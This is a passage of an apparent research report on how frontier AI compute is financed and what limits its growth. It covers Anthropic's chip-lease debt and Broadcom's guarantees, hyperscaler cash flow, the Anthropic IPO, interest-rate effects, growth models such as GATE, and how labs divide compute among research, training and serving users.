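3. AI XPV Platform buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic. Lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so they never lend much more than the delivered equipment cost.
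4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt.

The debt has three parts, called tranches, which differ in who gets paid first.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | before B | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | after A1 and A2 | no |

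Broadcom, which supplies the chips, lends none of the $34.5 billion but has promised to cover up to $29 billion of losses on the A tranches. The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, partly because Broadcom's promise doesn't cover them and partly because they are repaid later. Epoch AI therefore treats 2.75 points as the most that Broadcom's support could be worth. On $24 billion, that is at most $660 million a year.

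The interest rate has a fairly small effect on what Anthropic pays. Repaying $1 billion over five years costs about $236 million a year at 5.75% and $254 million at 8.5%, a difference of 8%. Broadcom's support probably mattered more because it let more lenders take part. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026), most of the debt received an investment-grade rating, meaning a rating agency considered it relatively safe. Insurers and pension funds are major buyers of bonds with such ratings.

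### How the data centres were financed

The chips also need housing, and five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for Anthropic. The last column shows each project's debt divided by its power capacity.

| Project | Developer | IT power | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
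| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |
| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.2 billion | $10.6 million |

The average is close to the $12 million per megawatt that Epoch AI gives for buildings, land and utility works, so lenders appear to be paying for most of the construction.

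Anthropic rents these buildings through Fluidstack, a cloud company. Fluidstack pays rent to the project companies, which repay the lenders. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the loss. At Lake Mariner, for example, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a single payment towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

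Google's support at Lake Mariner starts only when Fluidstack's ten-year lease begins. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 chip debt, which suggests that lenders see a real risk of delays or of losses that Google's support wouldn't cover.

### Who loses if Anthropic stops paying

If Anthropic defaulted on the chip lease, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the racks sold. The A lenders would receive the proceeds first, and Broadcom would cover any shortfall, up to its limit. The table shows the losses from a default after lenders had paid out all $34.5 billion but before Anthropic had repaid any of it.

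| Racks sell for | A lenders lose | Broadcom pays | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | nothing | nothing | $2.5 billion |
| $15 billion | nothing | $15 billion | $4.5 billion |
| nothing | $1 billion | $29 billion | $4.5 billion |

The price of the racks would depend on why Anthropic had failed. A competitor that had taken Anthropic's customers might want the chips, but few companies would if demand for AI had collapsed. An analyst at the rating agency KBRA considers TPUs harder to lease again than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies use them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026).

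Fluidstack would lose the income it needs to pay rent on the data centres. Google would then cover part of what Fluidstack owed, and the developers would probably lose their investment before the lenders lost theirs. Buildings with a working power connection should also keep their value better than chips, since other companies could fill them with newer equipment.

Broadcom bears a further risk because it has agreed to let Anthropic postpone some of its rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a contract under which Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of chip rent with promissory notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic postponed $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion.

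Anthropic's financing becomes more expensive if it misses certain revenue conditions. The rate on new notes then rises to 13%, and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, which would dilute Anthropic's other shareholders.

### Whether the case can be repeated on a larger scale

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. It argues that lenders financed Anthropic's plan when the company was much smaller, so they should be willing to finance larger plans now that it has grown. The earlier deals also set prices and contract terms that later deals can copy.

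A second deal in October supports this. Three banks and Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for Anthropic's next Broadcom-supplied chips, with deliveries from 2027. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) reports that Broadcom backs about $43.5 billion of this. That leaves $19.5 billion, or 31% of the total, without Broadcom's backing, compared with 13% in the first deal, so lenders were prepared to risk far more money without it.

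That junior debt may have been harder to place than the total suggests. The announcement said only that Blackstone would provide "the committed portion". The Business Times' *Broadcom amassing US$60 billion to fund chips for Anthropic* reported that Blackstone had planned to commit $9 billion of an $18 billion tranche and find other lenders for the rest.

Both deals also depend on the same supplier, Broadcom, whose promises could cost it $29 billion in the first and about $43 billion in the second. With the $42 billion of notes, Broadcom could have as much as $114 billion at risk on one customer, assuming the arrangements don't overlap. The rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that several such deals in a short period would increase the risk.

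Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for frontier labs by 2028. This would take $520 billion at Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, or $690 billion at roughly the first deal's cost per gigawatt. If Broadcom supported 69% to 87% of the debt, as it has so far, its support would grow to between $360 billion and $600 billion, five to eight times the $72 billion in the first two deals. More likely, lenders would have to accept less support or get it from other companies.

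In August, Nvidia announced a partnership with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI, some of it to help customers buy its chips. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom has to offer similar help to compete. But a slump in AI would reduce both companies' sales while forcing them to cover their customers' defaults. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, warned that supplier guarantees may make individual lenders safer while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

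Epoch AI's conclusion is well supported for the sums in these two deals but much weaker for trillions of dollars, because the deals depended partly on two suppliers with far more financial strength than Anthropic. Anthropic itself warns in its prospectus that if its partners lose their financing, contracted capacity may arrive late, cost more or never arrive, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026).

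### Hyperscalers now spend more cash than they generate

The hyperscalers used to pay for most AI data centres with profits from advertising, software and online shopping. By the third quarter of 2026, three of the four largest had negative free cash flow, meaning their capital spending exceeded the cash their operations generated.

| Company | Capital spending, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter |
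|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion |

These figures come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, and Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays Financial Times reporting. A year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had positive free cash flow of $36.4 billion.

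Some of the change had other causes. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion EU fine and built up a stock of TPUs to sell. Microsoft's result looked better because suppliers delivered some capacity late, which kept its spending about $5 billion below plan. Amazon's free cash flow was −$42.4 billion for the year to September 2026, but it had been negative before. It was −$23.5 billion in the year to June 2022, according to International Business Times UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026), and later became positive again.

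Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% on 29 October, their largest one-day fall since the company went public, and Amazon's fell about 7% after the market closed. Meta's had dropped a week earlier (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). The four companies lost nearly $900 billion of market value. Capital spending was not the only reason, since Google's search advertising also fell short of expectations. The three companies' cloud businesses were growing 39% to 103% a year, so the fall in share prices doesn't show that demand for compute had weakened.

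According to Reuters figures reported in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), the combined cash from operations of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle rose 29% to $542.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while their capital spending doubled to $556.9 billion. It was the first time since 2011 that the five had together spent more than they generated.

The companies paid for part of this by cutting share buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion. Alphabet and Meta spent $66.5 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in 2026. The companies can't make this saving again, so further spending has to come from growth in their businesses or from outside capital.

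At the same pace, the five would generate about $725 billion in cash from operations in all of 2026. Another 29% increase would bring that to around $935 billion in 2027. Wachter and Wachter expect the five to spend $1.09 trillion that year, which would leave a gap of about $155 billion. 王 reports an industry forecast of $1.3 trillion, which would leave about $365 billion. Dividends would add roughly $50 billion to either gap. If capital spending then rose by 70% and cash from operations by 29%, the gap in 2028 would be $650 billion to $1 trillion.

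Alphabet already plans to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta plans to sell $95 billion with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Together these sales could cover the smaller of the two gaps for 2027. SpaceX depends far more on outside money. It plans to invest $278 billion in 2027, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $14.6 billion.

Lenders have started to show some caution. SpaceX sold $25 billion of investment-grade bonds in June, and lenders were surprised by how far the price fell immediately afterwards. The rating agency S&P lowered its outlook on Meta's credit rating from stable to negative, according to Expansión's *La IA no es un negocio rentable* (2026). S&P expects Meta's capital spending to reach $225–252 billion, up from $135–145 billion in 2026.

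S&P also forecasts negative free cash flow for six hyperscalers, including SpaceX, in 2026 and 2027, with a recovery only by 2029. Companies can still borrow after a downgraded outlook or a quarter of negative free cash flow, but hyperscalers that once paid for other companies' compute from spare cash now compete with those companies for loans.

### Anthropic's share sale and OpenAI's delay

Anthropic went public in November, despite the fall in technology stocks. It priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and increased the number on offer by about 19%. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the public sale raised a record $81.3 billion and that a private sale added $26 billion.

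Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, their first day of trading, and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% since early October. Investors evidently wanted to own a leading lab even while selling shares in the companies that build its data centres.

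Anthropic's seven founders received about $1.9 billion of the total for their own shares, so the company raised around $105 billion before fees. It already had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit at the end of September. Together, these amount to about $252 billion, or 56% of the $447.5 billion of compute commitments it expects to incur before December 2030. Anthropic could therefore pay for several years of these commitments even if its revenue fell well short of its plans, provided the credit remained available.

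Anthropic can also borrow more. Besides the notes for Broadcom, it has agreements with Amazon and Google, and the three companies could together take another $77 billion of notes convertible into shares. The three main rating agencies had not published ratings for Anthropic when it filed its prospectus. Tony Trzcinka, a bond investor at Impax Asset Management, said its finances supported an investment-grade rating, but he expected the agencies to look closely at its future commitments, its short history and its financing from some of its own suppliers.

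OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing, but Sam Altman then said it would not happen in 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. Khaleej Times gives next year as the earliest likely date. With an operating loss of almost $11 billion a quarter, OpenAI needs about $44 billion a year from investors or lenders before it pays for any expansion. Anthropic's reception should make that money easier to raise, but investors may ask for better terms from a company whose run rate has stopped growing.

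Share sales can't finance much of the industry's spending. Anthropic's deal and SpaceX's $75 billion listing in June together raised about $182 billion, an unusually large sum for one year. The same amount in 2028 would cover 5% to 6% of the $3 trillion to $4 trillion that Dylan Patel expects the industry to spend. Anthropic sold about 7% of itself and could sell more, but only while its share price stays high.

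### Whether AI borrowing could raise interest rates for everyone

AI companies may be willing to pay much higher interest rates than other borrowers. Dylan Patel thinks Anthropic would pay 20% interest to build more of its own capacity, because renting from SpaceX costs even more. Even at 20%, repaying $38 billion per gigawatt over five years would cost about $12.7 billion a year plus running costs, compared with the $50 billion he gives for renting a gigawatt from SpaceX.

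If savings don't grow as fast as this demand for loans, other borrowers have to offer higher rates too, which economists call crowding out. Dylan Patel suggests that Meta, which recently borrowed at 5% to 6%, might pay 8% by 2029, though he says he is guessing. He argues that everyone else would then pay about 2.5 percentage points more. Banks would suffer because the rates they pay rise sooner than the rates they earn on existing loans. Shares in companies with steady profits would also fall, since investors could earn more by lending.

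Part of that argument goes too far. Lenders might charge Meta more simply because it had become riskier, which would not raise interest rates on mortgages or government bonds. Only the part of the increase that comes from competition for savings would spread to other borrowers.

Dwarkesh Patel is mainly worried about governments. By his figures, interest takes about 20% of US federal tax revenue. If interest rates rose by one percentage point, that share would reach 25% within five years as the government refinanced old debt. A five-point increase would raise it to more than 40%, or more than 60% including new borrowing of about $2 trillion a year.

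He still expects the United States to cope, because it could tax the data centres on its territory. This would require changing the tax system, since taxes on wages and personal income provide over 80% of federal revenue and corporate taxes less than 10%. He thinks countries such as Pakistan and Nigeria are in much greater danger, because they have large debts and little tax revenue and must renew their loans often.

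Dwarkesh Patel cites the economist Basil Halperin, who expects a second "Volcker shock". In the early 1980s, Paul Volcker's Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply to fight inflation, and by Patel's count some 40 countries defaulted during that decade. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Volcker wanted to restrain the economy, while an AI boom would raise rates by adding to demand. Countries that export chips, metals or energy could earn more even as their debts became more expensive.

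Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel mostly agree about the danger but draw different conclusions from it. Dwarkesh Patel asked why the labs couldn't pay for expansion themselves if their revenue kept tripling. Dylan Patel replied that they would borrow anyway, because they earn more on each borrowed dollar than they pay in interest. He expects higher interest rates, regulation and public anger to keep construction below what would be profitable. Dwarkesh Patel puts more weight on the high returns, which would keep drawing money towards AI and away from governments and other companies.

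How serious this becomes depends on the amount borrowed. Dylan Patel's figure of $5 trillion over six years averages about $830 billion a year, less than half of what the US government borrows. Borrowing of that size could push interest rates up somewhat, especially since most of it would come in the later years, but it seems unlikely to cause a wave of defaults on its own.

Fourfold growth would require world capital spending on AI to reach $7 trillion to $9 trillion in 2029. If the five hyperscalers' cash from operations kept growing 29% a year, it would cover about $1.6 trillion of that. Chip companies could contribute some of their profits, but most of the remaining $5 trillion or more would have to come from the world's savers. That is over twice what the US government now borrows in a year. If this demand raised interest rates, most of the countries least able to afford the increase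 would have no data centres to tax.

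## Whether faster economic growth could make it affordable

Faster economic growth could pay for far more compute than the world buys now, but probably not for fourfold growth in compute every year. If AI spending stayed at a constant share of world output, fourfold growth would require output to nearly triple every year. Economic growth of 30% a year, ten times the recent average, would let new compute grow only about 1.8-fold a year.

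Epoch AI is therefore right that continued fourfold growth requires AI to accelerate the economy dramatically, but even that would not be enough unless AI also took a rising share of output. That share can rise very quickly until it reaches some limit, whereas output grows more slowly but can keep growing.

### A larger share of output, or a larger economy

Suppose AI capital spending cannot exceed 10% of world output, which is $11.5 trillion a year at present. Starting from $1 trillion and multiplying by 2.7 a year, spending reaches the limit in two and a half years:

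ln(11.5 ÷ 1) ÷ ln(2.7) = 2.5 years

At a multiplier of 3.1, it takes 2.2 years.

The 10% limit is a generous assumption, since the American railway and housing booms peaked at 6% to 7% of US GDP. Dwarkesh Patel estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI capital spending could be close to a tenth of the world economy by the end of 2030. If all of it went to US sites, it would equal a quarter to a third of the country's present output. He conceded that perhaps "we just won't allow it". Raising the limit to 20% would extend fourfold growth by only about eight months.

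Once the share stops rising, spending can grow only as fast as output:

growth in new compute = growth in output × growth in price-performance

If output grows 30% a year and price-performance improves 40% a year, new compute grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year (1.30 × 1.40). The next table shows the result for other rates.

| Yearly growth in world output | Price-performance up 30% a year | Up 40% | Up 50% |
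|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 10% | 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 30% | 1.7-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 100% | 2.6-fold | 2.8-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Output growth needed for fourfold | 208% | 186% | 167% |

Faster economic growth would also delay the limit less than one might expect. The table below shows the share of world output that fourfold growth would take if price-performance improved 40% a year and the faster economic growth began in 2028.

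| Year | Economy grows 3% a year | 30% a year | 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2028 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| 2029 | 6.7% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| 2030 | 19% | 9.2% | 2.5% |
| 2031 | 52% | 20% | 3.6% |
| 2032 | more than 100% | 45% | 5.2% |
| 2033 | – | 98% | 7.4% |

With 30% economic growth, AI spending would stay below the limit through 2030, one year longer than in an ordinary economy. An economy that doubled every year could support fourfold growth through 2033.

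After that, growth in the total stock of compute would slow over a few years. If annual growth in new supply dropped from 4-fold to 1.8-fold, the stock would grow about 2.4-fold in the first year, twofold in the second and 1.9-fold in the third. New supply would still rise tenfold every four years, which is rapid by most standards.

Cheaper compute could make up the difference only if AI also transformed chipmaking. If the economy grew 30% a year, price-performance would have to triple every year to sustain fourfold annual growth in compute, far more than even the 91% gain of 2025.

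A larger economy also helps only if enough of the extra output reaches the buyers of compute. Dylan Patel believes that users keep most of the value AI creates. He says the trading firm Jane Street, for example, earns far more by using Anthropic's models than Anthropic earns in profit by selling them. Jane Street could invest its gains in data centres, but it could also spend them on something else.

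### AI as labour that investment can multiply

Investment normally adds machines and buildings but not workers. Each additional machine has fewer workers to use it, so it adds less output than the last one. Long-run growth therefore depends on population and technology. If AI could do every job, investment could add workers too. Doubling the number of chips, robots, factories and power plants would then roughly double output, and the economy could reinvest part of that output in doubling them again.

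Economists call this the AK model, because output equals A × K, where K is capital (now including AI workers) and A is the output that a dollar of capital produces in a year. Growth is then:

growth = share of output reinvested × output per dollar of capital − depreciation

Suppose a dollar of capital produces $0.50 of output a year, the economy reinvests 40% of its output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Output then grows by 0.40 × 0.50 − 0.05, or 15% a year. To nearly triple its output every year, an economy that reinvested half of that output would need each dollar of capital to produce almost $4 a year.

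The growth rate of a fully automated economy therefore depends on how quickly its machines can make more machines. Dwarkesh Patel cites the researcher Damon Binder, who studied this with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. Patel thinks such an economy could eventually double every year, though not within five years, and would grow by at least tens of percent a year. If spending on compute stayed a constant share of output, doubling every year would support only 2.8-fold annual growth in compute.

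A rough calculation shows why investors might want to build so much. Dwarkesh Patel supposes that a gigawatt of compute could do the work of a million office workers. At $100,000 each, that work would be worth $100 billion a year, and the gigawatt would cost about $38 billion to build. But the work might not stay that valuable. Dylan Patel replied that adding a million software engineers would lower the price of software engineering.

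### The GATE model

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model combines AI labour with estimates of AI progress. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a three-step loop.

1. Investment pays for chips and for research that improves hardware and software.
2. Larger training runs enable AI to do a larger fraction of all tasks, and the rest of the compute runs AI workers on those tasks.
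3. AI workers, human workers and capital produce output, and the economy reinvests part of it.

In simple form, the equation for output is:

output = technology × labour^(1−α−μ) × capital^α × fixed resources^μ

Here α and μ are the weights of capital and of resources that nobody can increase, such as land. Technology outside AI stays constant. Total labour combines the work done on every task:

labour = (average over all tasks of work^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

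Humans work on every task, while AI workers contribute only to the automated ones. The default value of ρ is −0.65, and a negative ρ means that plenty of work on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another.

The formula implies a limit on how much partial automation can increase total labour. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for a fraction f of tasks. If the displaced workers do not move to other tasks, total labour rises by a factor of at most (1 − f)^(−1/0.65). If they do move, the limit is higher, at that factor divided by (1 − f).

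| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling on total labour if displaced workers don't move | If they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.03-fold | 1.05-fold |
| 30% | 1.7-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 50% | 2.9-fold | 5.8-fold |
| 90% | 35-fold | 345-fold |

An economy that automated 30% of tasks and then stopped could grow quickly for some years while AI workers and new capital arrived, but would slow again as it approached the ceiling. Rapid growth lasts only if automation continues until few tasks remain.

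Epoch AI's announcement of the *GATE* paper (2025) reports simulations in which compute investment exceeds 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. In these simulations, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its usual 3% a year while automation proceeds. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts GATE's optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Hyperscalers' capital spending that year was about $450 billion. This optimum is so high because workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, so automating their work even slightly sooner would be worth an enormous investment.

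In the default simulations, economic growth can exceed 20% a year once AI is able to do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year at about 50% to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho then made the assumptions less favourable in three ways: AI developers received only part of the benefit of their research, investors saw a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, and displaced workers did not change tasks. The first two changes lowered the initial investment from 24% of output to about 15%. With all three, the economy grew 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

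If the share of output spent on AI stayed constant, economic growth of 12% a year would support only 1.6-fold annual growth in compute. Most of the early increase in compute in GATE comes from raising that share, since the huge investments begin before AI produces much. Hardware research in the model could also improve price-performance by more than 40% a year, though by default each improvement makes the next one harder.

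GATE is weak evidence about how much companies will invest. In the model, a single planner makes all the decisions for the benefit of a typical household, whereas a real company receives only part of the benefit from its investment and has to find lenders. In the default simulation, world output grows 23% in 2027, which astonished the hosts of Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Potlogea and Ho themselves call that figure extremely unlikely.

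The model also overstates growth by assuming that AI can replace people in physical work without robots, and understates it by leaving out AI's effect on research in other fields. Potlogea and Ho found that large accelerations usually remained even when they made tasks much harder to substitute for one another. But the ceilings above fall sharply in that case. With ρ at −4, unlimited AI labour for half of all tasks would raise total labour by only 19% if displaced workers did not move to other tasks.

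### Tasks that resist automation

In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out conditions under which automation would accelerate growth, possibly without limit. They also showed how essential tasks that improve slowly could hold back the whole economy. As automated work becomes cheap, a larger share of the economy's spending and workers goes to the remaining tasks. Economists call this a Baumol effect, and Charles Jones calls the remaining tasks "weak links".

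Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, uses computers as the main example of how weak links limit growth. A desktop computer gives its user about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years despite enormous changes in technology. Jones thinks AI could raise it, but only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links, so he expects the large gains to take time.

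Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) estimates from US data that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so productivity at a task grows faster once machines take it over. Jones and Tonetti attribute about half of past economic growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

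Jones and Tonetti's projections vary widely with the assumptions. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports one in which output is 4% higher by 2040, which adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, and a growth explosion becomes detectable only after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti consider possible. Past data cannot settle this disagreement, since no earlier technology could take over most human work.

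Timing matters as much as the eventual growth rate. Conversable Economist, in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), finds Jones's case for a slow start convincing. If Jones is right, faster growth will arrive well after 2031, the year by which OpenAI and Anthropic could be using 80% of the world's compute.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years, according to Potlogea and Ho. His method multiplies the share of work that AI will affect by the average saving on that work. If AI affected 10% of work and saved 15% of its cost, for example, the economy would gain 1.5%. Two percent of US GDP is about $650 billion a year, less than the $1.09 trillion that the five largest hyperscalers may spend in 2027. If Acemoglu is right, US gains alone would not cover even that spending, although customers elsewhere would contribute.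 But his method is better suited to AI that makes existing work cheaper than to AI that takes over most work or creates new industries.

Physical investment can hold back growth even where AI is able to do the work. GATE represents this with an extra cost for expanding quickly:

cost = investment + a × investment² ÷ (2 × existing capital)

If a is one year, doubling an economy's capital within a year raises the price of the new capital to 1.5 times normal, and tripling it raises the price to twice normal. This probably understates the penalty for chips, because paying twice as much cannot double fab output by next year.

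Public opposition could add to the delays. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by The Economist of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first quarter of 2026 because of local resistance. Cancellations over three years came to $85 billion, or about five weeks of the hyperscalers' current spending.

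Potlogea and Ho think the sceptics are too confident. They point out that anyone can add obstacles to a model until its growth looks familiar, and at some point this builds the conclusion into the assumptions. They also criticize anyone who considers explosive growth certain. That seems a fair reading of the models, which differ mostly in how soon AI can do the last and hardest tasks.

### Feedback from output to compute

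Better AI raises output, higher output pays for more compute, and more compute makes AI better. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this loop to make AI progress accelerate by itself. Leaving aside data and better software, the condition is:

(% rise in output when AI improves by 1%) × (% by which AI improves when compute rises by 1%) > 1

In other words, a 1% increase in compute has to raise output by more than 1%.

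Growth in compute has had a very weak effect on world output so far. The world's stock of compute tripled in 2025, while world output rises by 3% in an ordinary year. Even if AI had caused all of that growth, each additional 1% of compute would have raised output by only about 0.03%. Some benefits of that compute will come later, and the effect should strengthen as AI automates more tasks, but it would have to become more than 30 times as strong for 1% more compute to raise output by 1%.

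The same loop can run through a single company, with revenue in place of world output, and it looks much stronger there. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute grew almost fivefold in 2025 and their revenue run rate grew 4.7-fold, so revenue rose by nearly 1% for each 1% increase in compute. Better software and new products also contributed, so this ratio overstates the effect of compute alone. As the labs use up the headroom, their growth will depend more on the much weaker loop through the whole economy.

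AI can also improve the software used to train it, which might speed up progress without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would keep progress accelerating if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research 15% more productive. Reports from Anthropic staff imply about 9%, which is probably too high. The 15% figure is very rough, and Cunningham and colleagues don't give a similar estimate for the economic loops, which they expect to be slower.

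They also consider the possibility that the world will "run out of GDP", an idea from forthcoming work by Basil Halperin, one of the authors. Productivity might grow too slowly to pay for ever larger AI investments, even if AI improved quickly in some fields. Progress may be fastest in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and much slower in work that is harder to check. Labs could then make rapid technical progress while the economy still grew at an ordinary rate.

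### Productivity, GDP and interest rates so far

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, or by about 0.5% and 0.3% a year. Coding agents did not work well for most of the earlier period, so the survey is better evidence about earlier AI than about the tools companies bought in 2026.

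Technical workers report much larger gains. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, they estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. People often misjudge their own productivity, but both surveys could be right. Technical work is only part of what most firms do, and workers who finish it faster may just wait longer for someone else's decision.

A new data centre counts towards GDP before anyone uses it, so AI's contribution to GDP is easy to misread. Dylan Patel says that AI infrastructure accounted for most US economic growth at the end of 2025. The largest hyperscalers' capital spending rose by about one percentage point of US GDP between 2025 and the first nine months of 2026, although GDP excludes the value of imported chips. This kind of boost to growth lasts only while spending keeps rising. Growth that could pay for more compute would have to come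 from companies using AI. Cunningham and colleagues say AI's measured contribution to GDP is still small relative to its capabilities.

A larger contribution from AI could remain hard to detect for another year or two. AI revenue was about 0.3% of world output in October 2026. If it tripled within a year and the whole increase were new output, world growth would rise by about 0.6 percentage points, which economists could easily attribute to something else. GDP also misses benefits that people don't pay for. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that chatbots are worth far more to their users than AI companies earn from them, but the companies can't buy chips with value they don't collect as revenue.

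Interest rates could rise before output does, because they depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in a few years has less reason to save now, while a company that expects high returns wants to borrow more. Both would raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Dwarkesh Patel argues that real rates should end up close to the economy's growth rate, which would mean tens of percent in a fully automated economy.

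Lenders do not appear to expect the economy to grow at anything like 30% a year soon. Most of the debt in Anthropic's first chip financing pays between 5% and 6% a year before inflation, as does Meta's recent borrowing. Few lenders would accept such rates for five years if they expected such growth in that time. They may be wrong about AI, but their expectations affect how much money is available for data centres now.

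A rise in interest rates alone would not show that faster growth was coming, since heavy government borrowing or the data centre boom itself could also raise them. The evidence would be much stronger if real rates on safe long-term bonds rose while productivity also grew faster in industries that use AI but don't build it.

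## What slower compute growth would do to training runs and AI capabilities

If a frontier lab's compute stopped growing fourfold a year, the lab could still enlarge its training runs at the old pace for another year or two, because the final training of new models uses only about a tenth of its compute. After that, its models would probably improve more slowly. The size of the slowdown would depend mainly on whether finding better algorithms also requires more compute, or whether AI systems that do research could find them without it.

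### How labs divide their compute

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed the period was two years, so it counted $2 billion for research.

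OpenAI spent only about $500 million of the $5 billion on final training runs for models it released. Most of that went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give a cost of roughly $400 million. The other $4.5 billion went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

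| Lab and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74%, including 7% for final training | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least 51% | up to 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | up to 34% |
| Dylan Patel's rough split for a leading lab | 60%, including 10% for final training | 40% |

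Tom's Hardware estimated the Anthropic figures from the company's prospectus, and the figures include free users as well as paying ones. Anthropic describes its compute as a single shared resource and does not publish how it divides that compute.

Small labs also spend most of their R&D compute budget on work other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers that had published their accounts before going public. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Their share of the computation performed is probably larger, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

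### How far a lab can shift compute into training

A lab that starts with Patel's split and raises final training from 10% to 40% of its compute could make its training runs four times as large without new chips. Frontier training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so this increase equals ten to twelve months of growth at that rate, and the lab can make it only once. The extra 30 percentage points would have to come from research, which would fall from 50% to 20%, or from inference, which would fall from 40% to 10%.

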